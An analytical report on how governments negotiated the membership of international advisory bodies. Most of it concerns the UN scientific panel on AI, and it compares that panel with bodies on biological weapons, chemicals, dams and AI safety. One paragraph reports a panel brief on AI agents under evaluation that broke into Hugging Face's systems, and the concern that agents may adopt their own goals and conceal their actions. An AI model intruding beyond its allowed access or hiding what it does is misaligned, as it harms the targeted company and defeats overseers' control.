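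The talks on the two mechanisms also delay each other. Some delegations want the mechanisms to have equal prominence, so negotiators have been giving them matching texts. India, which was leading the talks on trade restrictions, said that many delegations could not be seen to give way on one issue before knowing what they would get on the others, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Meyer reminded the meeting that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

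Russia used this linkage openly on 18 August. It would not approve a reserve list of up to ten experts to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee until another delegation accepted a paragraph in a different part of the report. When Meyer asked whether it had any problem with the list itself, Russia pointed to the other paragraph. It held back text on choosing the mechanism's officers for the same reason. Neither dispute was really about who should sit on the body, though a count of open paragraphs would have included both as disputes over composition.

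The American objection to regional and gender balance, by contrast, concerns the membership directly. Settling the trade and verification questions would not remove it, although the United States might drop it as part of a final bargain. The Russian objection to conflict-of-interest statements also concerns the experts. Disputes over composition have therefore contributed to the delay, but probably less than the decision to put so many old disputes into a single text that needs consensus.

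Guthrie wrote in February that a few delegations were holding up progress, and in August he named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. But his own daily reports also show objections from the United States, which stood alone on the balance wording and opposed the wider pool of donors. Guthrie also saw a problem in turnover among diplomats, who change posts every few years. By February, only a handful of those in the room had taken part in the efforts before 2022 to explain how scientific advice works.

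Small groups made the August session more productive. They made measurable progress, especially on the science mechanism, according to *Risky Business*, a blog from NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats. But governments with one or two diplomats in Geneva could not attend every group. Spain said it had missed the talks about balance because it was in other meetings, and Australia first saw another group's text when it appeared on the screen. The full meeting then lost some of the time the small groups had saved.

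The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate ends. The next Review Conference, in 2027, could then create the mechanism, more than four years after governments decided to develop one. Meyer warned that the report has to let the conference act at once, because if the conference only starts another process, the mechanism might have to wait until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said failure could send governments back to where they were in 2021. A few delegates have begun to discuss moving the wider effort against biological weapons to a different forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons and could cover scientific advice that helps investigate alleged attacks.

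### The chemicals panel: founding first, details later

Governments set up the science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution differently. The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 that the panel should be created and hoped negotiators would finish preparing it by the end of 2024. They founded it about six months late, in June 2025, in Punta del Este, Uruguay.

The founding text settled the panel's purpose and main bodies, including a plenary for governments and a committee of experts, as in the biodiversity panel. Governments left the detailed rules for selecting experts and handling conflicts of interest to the plenary, which first met in Geneva in February 2026. Conflicts of interest matter a great deal because chemical companies employ many of the specialists and have money at stake in the findings.

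Governments decided to hold both negotiations in 2022, although the biological weapons group did not meet until March 2023. The chemicals panel existed before that group had agreed on half of its draft. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chemicals negotiators were creating a single body, while the biological weapons group also had to deal with verification and trade. But founding the panel before settling its disclosure forms meant that a disagreement over them could no longer block its creation. However, governments carried those arguments into the panel's early meetings, when it also had to plan its work.

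### Seats for industry and affected groups: the World Commission on Dams

In the biological weapons talks, industry scientists would join the committee only if a government nominated them. The World Commission on Dams had to decide whether to include the opposing sides themselves as members. In April 1997, the World Bank and the conservation union IUCN brought together 39 people, including dam builders, officials and campaigners, in Gland, Switzerland. They agreed that an independent commission should review whether large dams had delivered what their builders promised.

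Negotiations over the choice of commissioners lasted until early 1998. Campaigners threatened to withdraw because they thought the first list of proposed members favored the industry and left out people displaced by dams. The organizers responded by enlarging the commission to 12 members, including Göran Lindahl, the head of the engineering company ABB, and Medha Patkar, who led the movement against dams on India's Narmada River. Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, chaired the commission.

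The added seats kept both sides on the commission, which began work in May 1998. All 12 members signed its November 2000 report, to which Patkar added a separate comment. But the commissioners served as individuals, and no government had agreed in advance to take their advice. India, one of the world's largest dam builders, rejected the commission's guidelines, and the World Bank declined to make them binding on its projects.

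## The UN scientific panel on AI: from five drafts to a vote

Governments negotiating the UN's scientific panel on AI disagreed about who should choose its experts and how closely governments should oversee them afterward. They kept the panel's size at 40 experts from May 2025 onward, whereas the World Commission on Dams had settled its dispute by adding seats. The text went through five drafts in four months before the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

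### Two ideas of a panel

In September 2024, world leaders agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI at the UN. They also agreed to hold a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups would hear the panel's findings. They left the panel's composition to later negotiations, led by diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, an official calendar of the talks, dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025.

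Developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China, or G77, which has 134 members. In its last comments before the first draft, the G77 supported a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists, which is roughly how the climate panel works. Many developing countries have few AI researchers, so they could not count on their own scientists to bring their concerns into the reports. A plenary would let their governments do so.

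Richer countries opposed this, and the need for speed supported their position. Tony Oweke, the former G77 negotiator, notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the climate panel takes six to seven years to complete an assessment and the biodiversity panel about three. Those cycles allow thorough review, but an AI report on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

The two facilitators leaned toward an independent panel. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they issued on 28 February, envisaged experts chosen on merit through open nominations, with a selection committee overseeing the process and no government plenary. It left open the difficult question of who would sit on the selection committee.

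### The zero draft: 20 experts and 40 advisers

The first full text, known as the zero draft, came out on 19 March. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, reproduced it clause by clause in a set of comments on behalf of business. The draft split the panel into two committees:

- an Expert Committee of 20, whom the Secretary-General would appoint
- an Advisory Committee of 40, whom the General Assembly would elect, with the seats divided equally among the five regional groups

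The Assembly would have elected the Advisory Committee, which made up two thirds of the panel's members but had little power. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, the Expert Committee would oversee all the panel's reports, decide what to study, and assign members of both committees to working groups. The Advisory Committee would only contribute to reports that the experts led. Its members would serve in a personal capacity, so the draft did not give the G77 the government representatives it had asked for.

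An equal division of the 40 seats would have given each regional group eight. A division in proportion to UN membership would have given the African and Asia-Pacific groups about 11 each, the Latin American and Caribbean group seven, the Western group six and the Eastern European group five. Compared with a proportional division, an equal one would have given three fewer seats to each of the two largest groups, which contain most of the G77, and three more to Eastern Europe.

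Outside groups wanted different designs. The ICC supported the small Expert Committee because it could move quickly, and wanted company scientists on the panel because so much AI expertise is in the private sector. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford University, kept a committee of 15 to 20 experts but replaced the 40 elected advisers with a council of 40 member states. That would have given governments their own body while keeping them out of the drafting. However, the Assembly would have had to choose which 40 of its 193 members got seats, and the same kind of dispute had delayed the Peacebuilding Commission.

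### Revision 1: a committee to choose the panel

Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and the facilitators issued a very different text on 15 May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a single panel of 40 experts and an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 to choose them. The Secretary-General would appoint ten committee members, and a new organ called the Plenary on AI would elect the other ten from member states' nominees.

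The Plenary was the main gain for developing countries. It would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to receive reports from the panel, discuss its work and give it input. CADE's summary mentions no power to approve reports, so the Plenary would have been weaker than its counterpart in the climate panel.

Richer countries kept an expert-only panel, and governments would have chosen only half of the selectors. But they had to accept a permanent government body with a right to comment, which they had opposed from the start. That body could later ask for approval rights, and the arrangement was due for review in two years.

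The appointment committee also had the practical drawback of moving the dispute over seats to an earlier stage, because governments would have had to agree on ten selectors before anyone could consider a scientist. The Assembly would first have had to set up the Plenary, which would then have had to hold an election. Even then, the 20 selectors could have split evenly, with the states' ten choices on one side and the Secretary-General's ten on the other.

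### Revision 2: a list from the Secretary-General

Delegations discussed the new text three times between 20 and 28 May. In revision 2, dated 4 June, the facilitators dropped both the appointment committee and the Plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people, whom the Assembly would appoint. The text that the UN General Assembly published asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and from others.

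This design needed only one selection and one decision by governments. It used an official already in office, so nobody had to set up anything first. But governments lost their elected selectors and their standing organ. Instead of meeting the Plenary twice a year, the panel would hold one annual discussion with the whole Assembly. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also records that revision 1 drew two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups, while revision 2 required only that one co-chair come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

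Both the G77 and some civil society groups that wanted less government control disliked the result. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the human rights organization Global Partners Digital, reported on 17 June that the G77 and China had said they could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital called revision 2 a "clear regression" toward a "more state-centric appointment process", because it had valued the independent committee.

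That criticism was only half right. States would make the final decision, but they could only approve or reject the names on a closed list. The Secretary-General, who would run the call, choose the reviewers and write the list, gained the most power.

Revision 2 also weakened the rules on conflicts of interest. The zero draft had required every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Revision 2 only encouraged candidates to do so, although it widened the definition of a conflict to include potential and perceived ones.

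### Nationality, affiliation and nominations

The Secretary-General's list remained in every later draft, and governments spent the summer negotiating the limits he would have to observe. The table shows those limits in revisions 2, 3 and 4 and in the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted.

| | Revision 2, 4 June | Revision 3, 24 June | Revision 4, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
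| Most members of one nationality | No limit | 2 | No limit | 2 |
| Most members with one affiliation | No limit | No limit | 2 | 2 |
| UN employees | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Member states' nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |

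Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly text answered some of the G77's complaints. It promised "balanced geographic representation" in its opening paragraph and doubled the maximum number of discussions with the Assembly. This restored the frequency of contact that governments would have had with the Plenary, but not the Plenary itself. Because no country can have more than two members, the 40 seats must go to at least 20 nationalities. The limit mainly affects the United States and China, which could otherwise have filled many seats on publication records alone.

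The ban on UN employees kept the rivalry among UN agencies off the panel, because an agency with a staff member on it could have used the seat to promote its own programs.

Revision 4 of the UN General Assembly text replaced the limit on members of the same nationality with a limit on members of the same affiliation. A university or company could have no more than two people on the panel, but a country with many universities and companies could have had far more. This version favored expertise over an even spread among countries. It partly offset this by asking the Secretary-General to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". But it dropped the reference to member states' nominations, so governments would have lost their only formal influence over who was selected.

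The adopted resolution restored both. It allows no more than two members "of the same nationality or affiliation" and calls for due consideration of nominations from member states, but no longer mentions other nominations. It also kept the sentence about developing countries. The last round of talks mostly added protections on composition and removed none. The drafts do not show which delegation asked for which change, but the restored clauses are the ones that matter most to countries without large AI industries.

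The limit on affiliation is harder to apply than the one on nationality, because the resolution does not define affiliation. The UN's *Panel Members* describes Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-chairs, as a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president of the research organization LawZero and founder of the institute Mila. Whoever applies the limit has to decide which of these roles count as affiliations.

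### Why the G77 let the text pass

By July the main dispute had shifted from the panel to a proposed Assembly resolution on AI governance. Revision 3 had called for this separate resolution before 2027, which would have required governments to negotiate AI policy itself. The proposal proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Revision 4 changed the resolution to a declaration, and the adopted text reduced it to consultations on "common understandings". CADE considers that last change the most significant between revision 4 and the final text.

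The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August. According to the UN summary of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the G77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that others should not mistake this for giving up its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

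Both descriptions fit the outcome. Governments do not sit on the panel, elect its officers or approve its reports, so richer countries got nearly everything they wanted on independence. The G77 gave up the plenary it wanted but got a co-chair from a developing country, the nationality limit, consideration for governments' nominees, and a chance to comment on the panel's work twice a year. The resolution also says at some length that the panel should help countries build their capacity to use AI, which was a G77 priority throughout and may have mattered more to some of its members than the seats.

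The United States let the AI text pass by consensus. That same morning it had demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, so it was willing to stand alone in the Assembly. It objected to the AI text six months later.

### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The resolution required the Secretary-General to publish his criteria and recommend 40 names, but set no method for narrowing the field. The call for candidates closed on 31 October 2025, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. More than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat.

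The UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* names the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its education and science agency (UNESCO), and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as the three reviewers. The zero draft had listed the same three bodies as the panel's secretariat, but governments removed their names in revision 2. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the technology office in particular. Although the three bodies could not place their own employees on the panel, they helped decide its membership as reviewers.

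Governments had argued little about this screening stage. Revision 1 would have put 20 named selectors in charge of it. The adopted resolution did not require anyone to explain why a particular scientist was left out.

Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026. Governments had eight days to examine the 40 people on it before voting.

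### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, though turnout had also been low in August, when only 134 voted on the text about former Soviet states.

The United States had asked for the vote. According to the UN's summary (2026), it registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The reasons it gave were all about the UN's role, and the summary includes no American criticism of any expert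 or of the regional balance. A different list of members would therefore probably not have changed its vote, although "as currently constituted" could be read as a complaint about the membership.

Ukraine's complaint was much narrower. It supported the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose this candidate and support the other 39. It therefore abstained, and explained why after the vote.

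The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention, so any claim that either agreed with the United States or Ukraine would be a guess. Both countries belong to the G77, which backed the list. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay recognized the Secretary-General's efforts to find experts from many regions and regretted the call for a vote. Mexico also praised the list's balance and regretted the vote on it "as a whole".

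Revision 2 described the list as closed. Revision 3 dropped that word, which might have left room to challenge a single name, but the Assembly still treated the list as a slate. That protected every candidate from individual objections, including any that might have been justified.

The slate worked because the Assembly could vote on it. The result was 117 in favor and two against, far above even a two-thirds threshold. Governments negotiating on biological weapons are considering a similar package for their experts, but they decide by consensus. Under that rule, the American objection alone would have left the AI panel without any members, and so would Ukraine's objection to one person if Ukraine had insisted on it.

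Winning the vote did not give the panel American support, though it can do much of its work from published research.

### How long each step took

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders agree to create the panel | 22 September 2024 | |
| First consultation | 17 January 2025 | 117 |
| Zero draft | 19 March 2025 | 61 |
| Revision 2, with the Secretary-General's list | 4 June 2025 | 77 |
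| Adoption of the terms of reference | 26 August 2025 | 83 |
| Close of the call for candidates | 31 October 2025 | 66 |
| List of 40 names | 4 February 2026 | 96 |
| Appointment | 12 February 2026 | 8 |
| First meeting | 3 March 2026 | 19 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 120 |

The panel first met 527 days after the political decision. Governments took 77 of those days to get from the zero draft to the final selection method. They had also discussed composition before the zero draft, and they kept adjusting the limits until August. They must have spent less than the 221 days from the first consultation to adoption arguing about composition, because the same talks covered the Global Dialogue and the proposed resolution on AI governance.

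Nearly four months passed before consultations began, and the UN took more than three months after the deadline to turn 2,600 applications into a list. These were the two longest intervals before the first meeting, and neither had much to do with bargaining over seats. An election in the Assembly might have avoided some of the screening, but it would have needed rounds of secret ballots to fill 40 seats.

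Whether the panel stalled depends on when one thinks governments meant it to start. Under the zero draft, the panel was to present its findings at the first Global Dialogue in September 2025, which was unrealistic because the panel did not yet exist. The adopted resolution moved the first full Dialogue to July 2026 in Geneva. By then the panel had its members, its officers and a report, so it met the only deadline that governments formally set.

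The panel met that deadline with a smaller report than the resolution describes, and called it preliminary. It had 120 days after its first meeting to produce the report. The UN (2026) announced at the same time that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

### A panel without rules

Under the resolution, the panel elects two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, and may set up working groups and consult outside experts. The resolution has no provisions for approving a report, settling a disagreement or replacing a member who leaves. Delegates in the biological weapons talks spent months on the replacement question alone.

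Oweke writes that governments left this out because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles, and instead adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency". In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of governments writes the rules and a bureau administers them. The AI panel has no plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to do both. He thinks this is a lot to ask of 40 people who live far apart, usually meet online and mostly do not know UN procedure.

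The gap also left the panel's members free to choose methods that suit a fast-moving subject. If governments had insisted on writing the rules, they could have argued about control again, and the panel might still have been waiting for the rules. At the February vote, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree among themselves on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

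A week after the panel released its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues complained that it did not explain how the panel decides what to write when members disagree. The report presents a broad consensus and adds that "no member endorses every point". Readers therefore know that some members disagreed, but not about what. A short record of dissenting views would have shown governments which findings were contested and given members who lost an argument a reason to stay.

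The same article criticized the report for relying heavily on results from AI companies and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The report itself warns that companies conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have had little choice, since companies hold much of the relevant data, but Tucker and colleagues wanted it at least to explain how it corrects for the problem.

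Governments have had some chance to comment. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, gave the General Assembly their first briefing in June, twelve days before the report came out. The panel has no duty to act on governments' views, but the presiding speaker told delegates that the briefing was a chance for the panel to hear them, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

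The panel's next publication was quicker and more pointed. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel released an unedited brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's finding that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and its graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

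A body that needed governments to approve each text could hardly have done this within a few months. But Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel therefore made its strongest criticism of a company so far through its lightest review process, which makes the criticism easier for that company or its government to dismiss.

### Members with company jobs and donors with company ties

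During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But according to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, names two members with company posts. Joelle Barral of France leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory.

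Both appointments comply with the resolution. Under the nationality limit, these members count as French and Ethiopian, even though American companies own their employers. The affiliation limit is two members per company, with no limit for the industry as a whole, so in theory 20 companies could have filled the panel.

There is a good case for including some company researchers. The most advanced systems are inside companies, and a panel without anyone who has worked on them could misjudge what they do. Company members are also a small minority on the panel. However, they may avoid findings that hurt their employers, and Oweke points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their own staff. Serving in a personal capacity does not remove that pressure, because members still have to return to their jobs.

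The resolution addresses this through disclosure. Candidates must declare all conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the declaration up to date once appointed. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it names no reviewer and sets no penalty for omissions. It also gives no one the power to make a member step aside from a topic, a power that the October 2025 draft on biological weapons gave to the mechanism's chair. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the preliminary report.

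Funding is a separate problem, which the founding resolution helped create. It calls for the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. Tucker and colleagues list the funders named in the report as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The report gives no amounts or conditions, so it barely meets the resolution's requirement that voluntary contributions be "made public in the interest of full transparency". Spain has an unusually large role, having led the negotiations jointly with Costa Rica, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and paid for part of its work.

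Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. On 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident, Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in the British newspaper *Byline Times*. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, he reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

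That acknowledgment is less damaging than it may sound. The resolution calls for declarations because experts are expected to have conflicts, and a tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. The September brief also makes it hard to argue that the panel is simply protecting OpenAI. Donors' interests could still, more subtly, affect which topics the panel chooses or how much weight it gives to some dangers over others. Settling that would require details such as who received money from whom, when, and whether the recipients worked on the report.

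The dispute is a foreseeable result of the compromise on the panel's composition. Governments kept themselves out of the panel to protect its independence, and without a plenary, no body is responsible for checking members' interests. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest after the February vote, when the Assembly had already appointed all 40 members, and the resolution names nobody who could examine the case. The easiest remedy now would be for the panel to publish members' declarations of interest, which it could do without asking governments for a new resolution.

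### The review and the next 40 seats

As of October 2026, the next formal decision on the panel's future is due at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments will then hold a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel. Until revision 2, the drafts said that the panel "shall be reviewed" at that session, but the adopted text says that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on continuing the terms of reference.

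The new wording is ambiguous. It does not abolish the panel if the Assembly fails to act, and the paragraph that establishes the panel has no end date. But "continuation" suggests that governments could choose to let the panel lapse, and critics could use the word to argue for that. The panel will probably have published only one comprehensive report by the time the Assembly considers the question.

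Governments could also reopen negotiations over the panel's composition. The G77 could ask again for a plenary, particularly if its members feel the panel has neglected capacity-building. Richer countries could answer that the panel delivered a report within four months of its first meeting because it had no plenary. The United States will be able to demand another vote, though it would lose if countries voted as they did in February.

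All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether they can serve again. The zero draft had allowed one renewal and given the first group of experts two-year terms so that not everyone would leave at once, but the adopted text dropped both provisions. Governments avoided the yearly arguments over vacancies that the Peacebuilding Commission's founders had accepted, but unless they change the terms at the review, they will have to fill the whole panel again at once. If the process takes as long as it did the first time, the UN will have to open the next call for candidates by late summer 2028.

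## Starting with willing governments: AI bodies outside the UN General Assembly

A few governments can found an advisory body on AI, agree on its rules among themselves and admit others later, without first winning over all 193 UN members. Since 2018, governments have tried this in groups of two to 38 countries.

Founding governments that already share a purpose have less to argue about. They can leave out a government that opposes the idea, the way the United States opposed the UN's AI panel, and nobody outside the group can demand a vote or block consensus. They can choose a narrower task, because they don't need extra clauses to bring in reluctant governments. Governments that consider joining later can see the body already working and read its reports before deciding.

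But the governments left out at the start have good reason to distrust the result. They did not choose the authors or the questions, and if they join later they have to accept rules that suited the founders. A report on AI risks by experts from rich countries may have little influence in countries that suspect it is meant to hold them back.

### The Global Partnership on AI

In June 2018 Canada and France agreed to promote an international study group on AI. That December Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which its sponsors compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They hoped to launch it with the rest of the G7.

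The United States was the only G7 member to hold out. American officials said publicly that the new body could become bureaucratic and that too much attention to regulation would hold back innovation. The G7 works by consensus, so it could not adopt the plan over that objection. France and Canada could have gone ahead with the other four members, since an organization outside the G7 did not need American approval, but they kept negotiating. The "panel" became a "partnership", with more emphasis on practical projects and less on assessing the state of knowledge.

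The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that changes to the group's scope had made this possible. He also presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

The Global Partnership on AI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Members had to support the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that also provided the secretariat.

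About 18 months passed between Trudeau's announcement and the launch. The American objection and the change of scope are documented causes of the delay. Other explanations are conjecture:

- The founders probably waited because so many leading AI companies were American, but the timing alone does not prove it.
- Rivalry with China may have moved Washington more than the new scope did. Kratsios gave both reasons, and nothing in his statements shows which mattered more.
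- The pandemic may have slowed the last few months of preparation, though the launch went ahead during it.

The dispute was about the body's purpose. Starting with a small group did not avoid it, because the founders wanted a member that did not yet share that purpose. None of the documented causes was a disagreement over how many seats each region should have.

The Partnership later admitted others, growing to 19 members by the end of 2020, 25 a year later and 29 by the end of 2022, when Senegal became the first African member. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and had 44 members, with countries outside the OECD taking part on equal terms. Much of the increase to 44 came from bringing in the remaining OECD countries, so it is weak evidence that outsiders had come to trust the Partnership.

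China was not a member at any of these stages. The Partnership grew mainly among similar countries, partly because members had to support certain principles. Such a requirement protects the founders' purpose but excludes the governments most likely to question it. The merger exposed another weakness of starting separately. The OECD already had AI principles, a staff and expert groups, so the Partnership duplicated part of its host's work from the beginning.

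### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report took a much simpler approach to seats. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 backed a scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

Each participating government names one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, so governments do not compete for places. For the first full edition, the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya, as well as from the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The panel is far broader than the Global Partnership was at its launch, although no body representing all states created it.

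Governments could agree to this easily because the seats carry little power. Panel members comment on drafts but cannot veto a finding or rewrite a passage. Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the text. The report recommends no particular policy. An expert who disagrees can argue with the writers, and the government that sent the expert can withhold its support.

The United States backed the previous edition of the report but withheld its support from the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organizations supported it, including the United Kingdom, China and the European Union, and it still came out on schedule.

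A government that backs the report has taken part in an assessment and accepted its publication, but it has not endorsed every sentence or promised to act on any of them. Still, China's support in 2026 is evidence that a venture begun by Western governments can keep China's participation. China had a nominee from the start, rather than being asked to join after others had settled the rules.

The arrangement depends heavily on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. No treaty or UN resolution guarantees the writers staff if a British government loses interest. But Britain can keep the work going when another large country withdraws.

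### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 agreeing to link their government institutes that test advanced AI. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Kenya was a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not among the initial members.

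The members are institutes or government offices with technical staff, so they can run the same tests on a model and compare results. This is a practical reason to keep the membership small, since a government with nobody able to run the tests could learn from the exercise but add little to it. Kenya's membership shows that the founders did not apply this standard strictly.

China has no seat in the network, even though Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network is built around close cooperation with American and British security agencies, so it would be hard to open to Chinese officials, and Chinese developers might be unwilling to have their models tested there. These reasons are plausible, but no public decision by the network confirms them.

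In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, a year after the United States had chaired the first meeting. Both countries had by then dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

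The new name describes a narrower purpose, which is to develop reliable ways to measure what AI systems can do. Governments that disagree about regulation can still want accurate tests, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. If so, the network kept an important member by reducing its ambitions, much as the Global Partnership had done to gain one in 2020.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

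China proposed its own international AI organization in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims go beyond advice to promoting cooperation and global governance on AI.

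The table compares WAICO's first signatories with the founding members of the Global Partnership and the institutes' network. The WAICO column uses the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*. The website is not an obvious source on diplomacy, but its list of 29 names includes every signatory that Xinhua named.

| Regional group | Global Partnership, 2020 | Institutes' network, 2024 | WAICO, July 2026 |
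|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Asia-Pacific | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Western European and other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| European Union, as a separate member | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 29 |

The Global Partnership began with no African members. WAICO began with no Western members, and none of the Partnership's founders were among its first signatories. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined the Partnership after its launch and later signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya, which also signed the agreement, belongs to the institutes' network. Joining a second body was a way for these governments to get more training or influence without leaving the first.

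Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at WAICO's launch, Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. A government with few AI specialists may value those places more than a say in someone else's risk assessment.

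China Economic Review calls WAICO an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, while the Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, describes an organization that treats the UN as the central forum. The two descriptions are compatible. WAICO is legally separate from the UN, so the General Assembly does not control its membership or budget, but its founders can still present it as supporting the UN's work.

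By November, 38 countries had signed, including Iran, which signed in August. China's foreign ministry counted all of them as founding members and invited more countries to join, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. By China's account, then, Western governments were free to join but had not. They may distrust an organization that China proposed, hosts and does most to run, just as some developing countries distrusted bodies led by the West.

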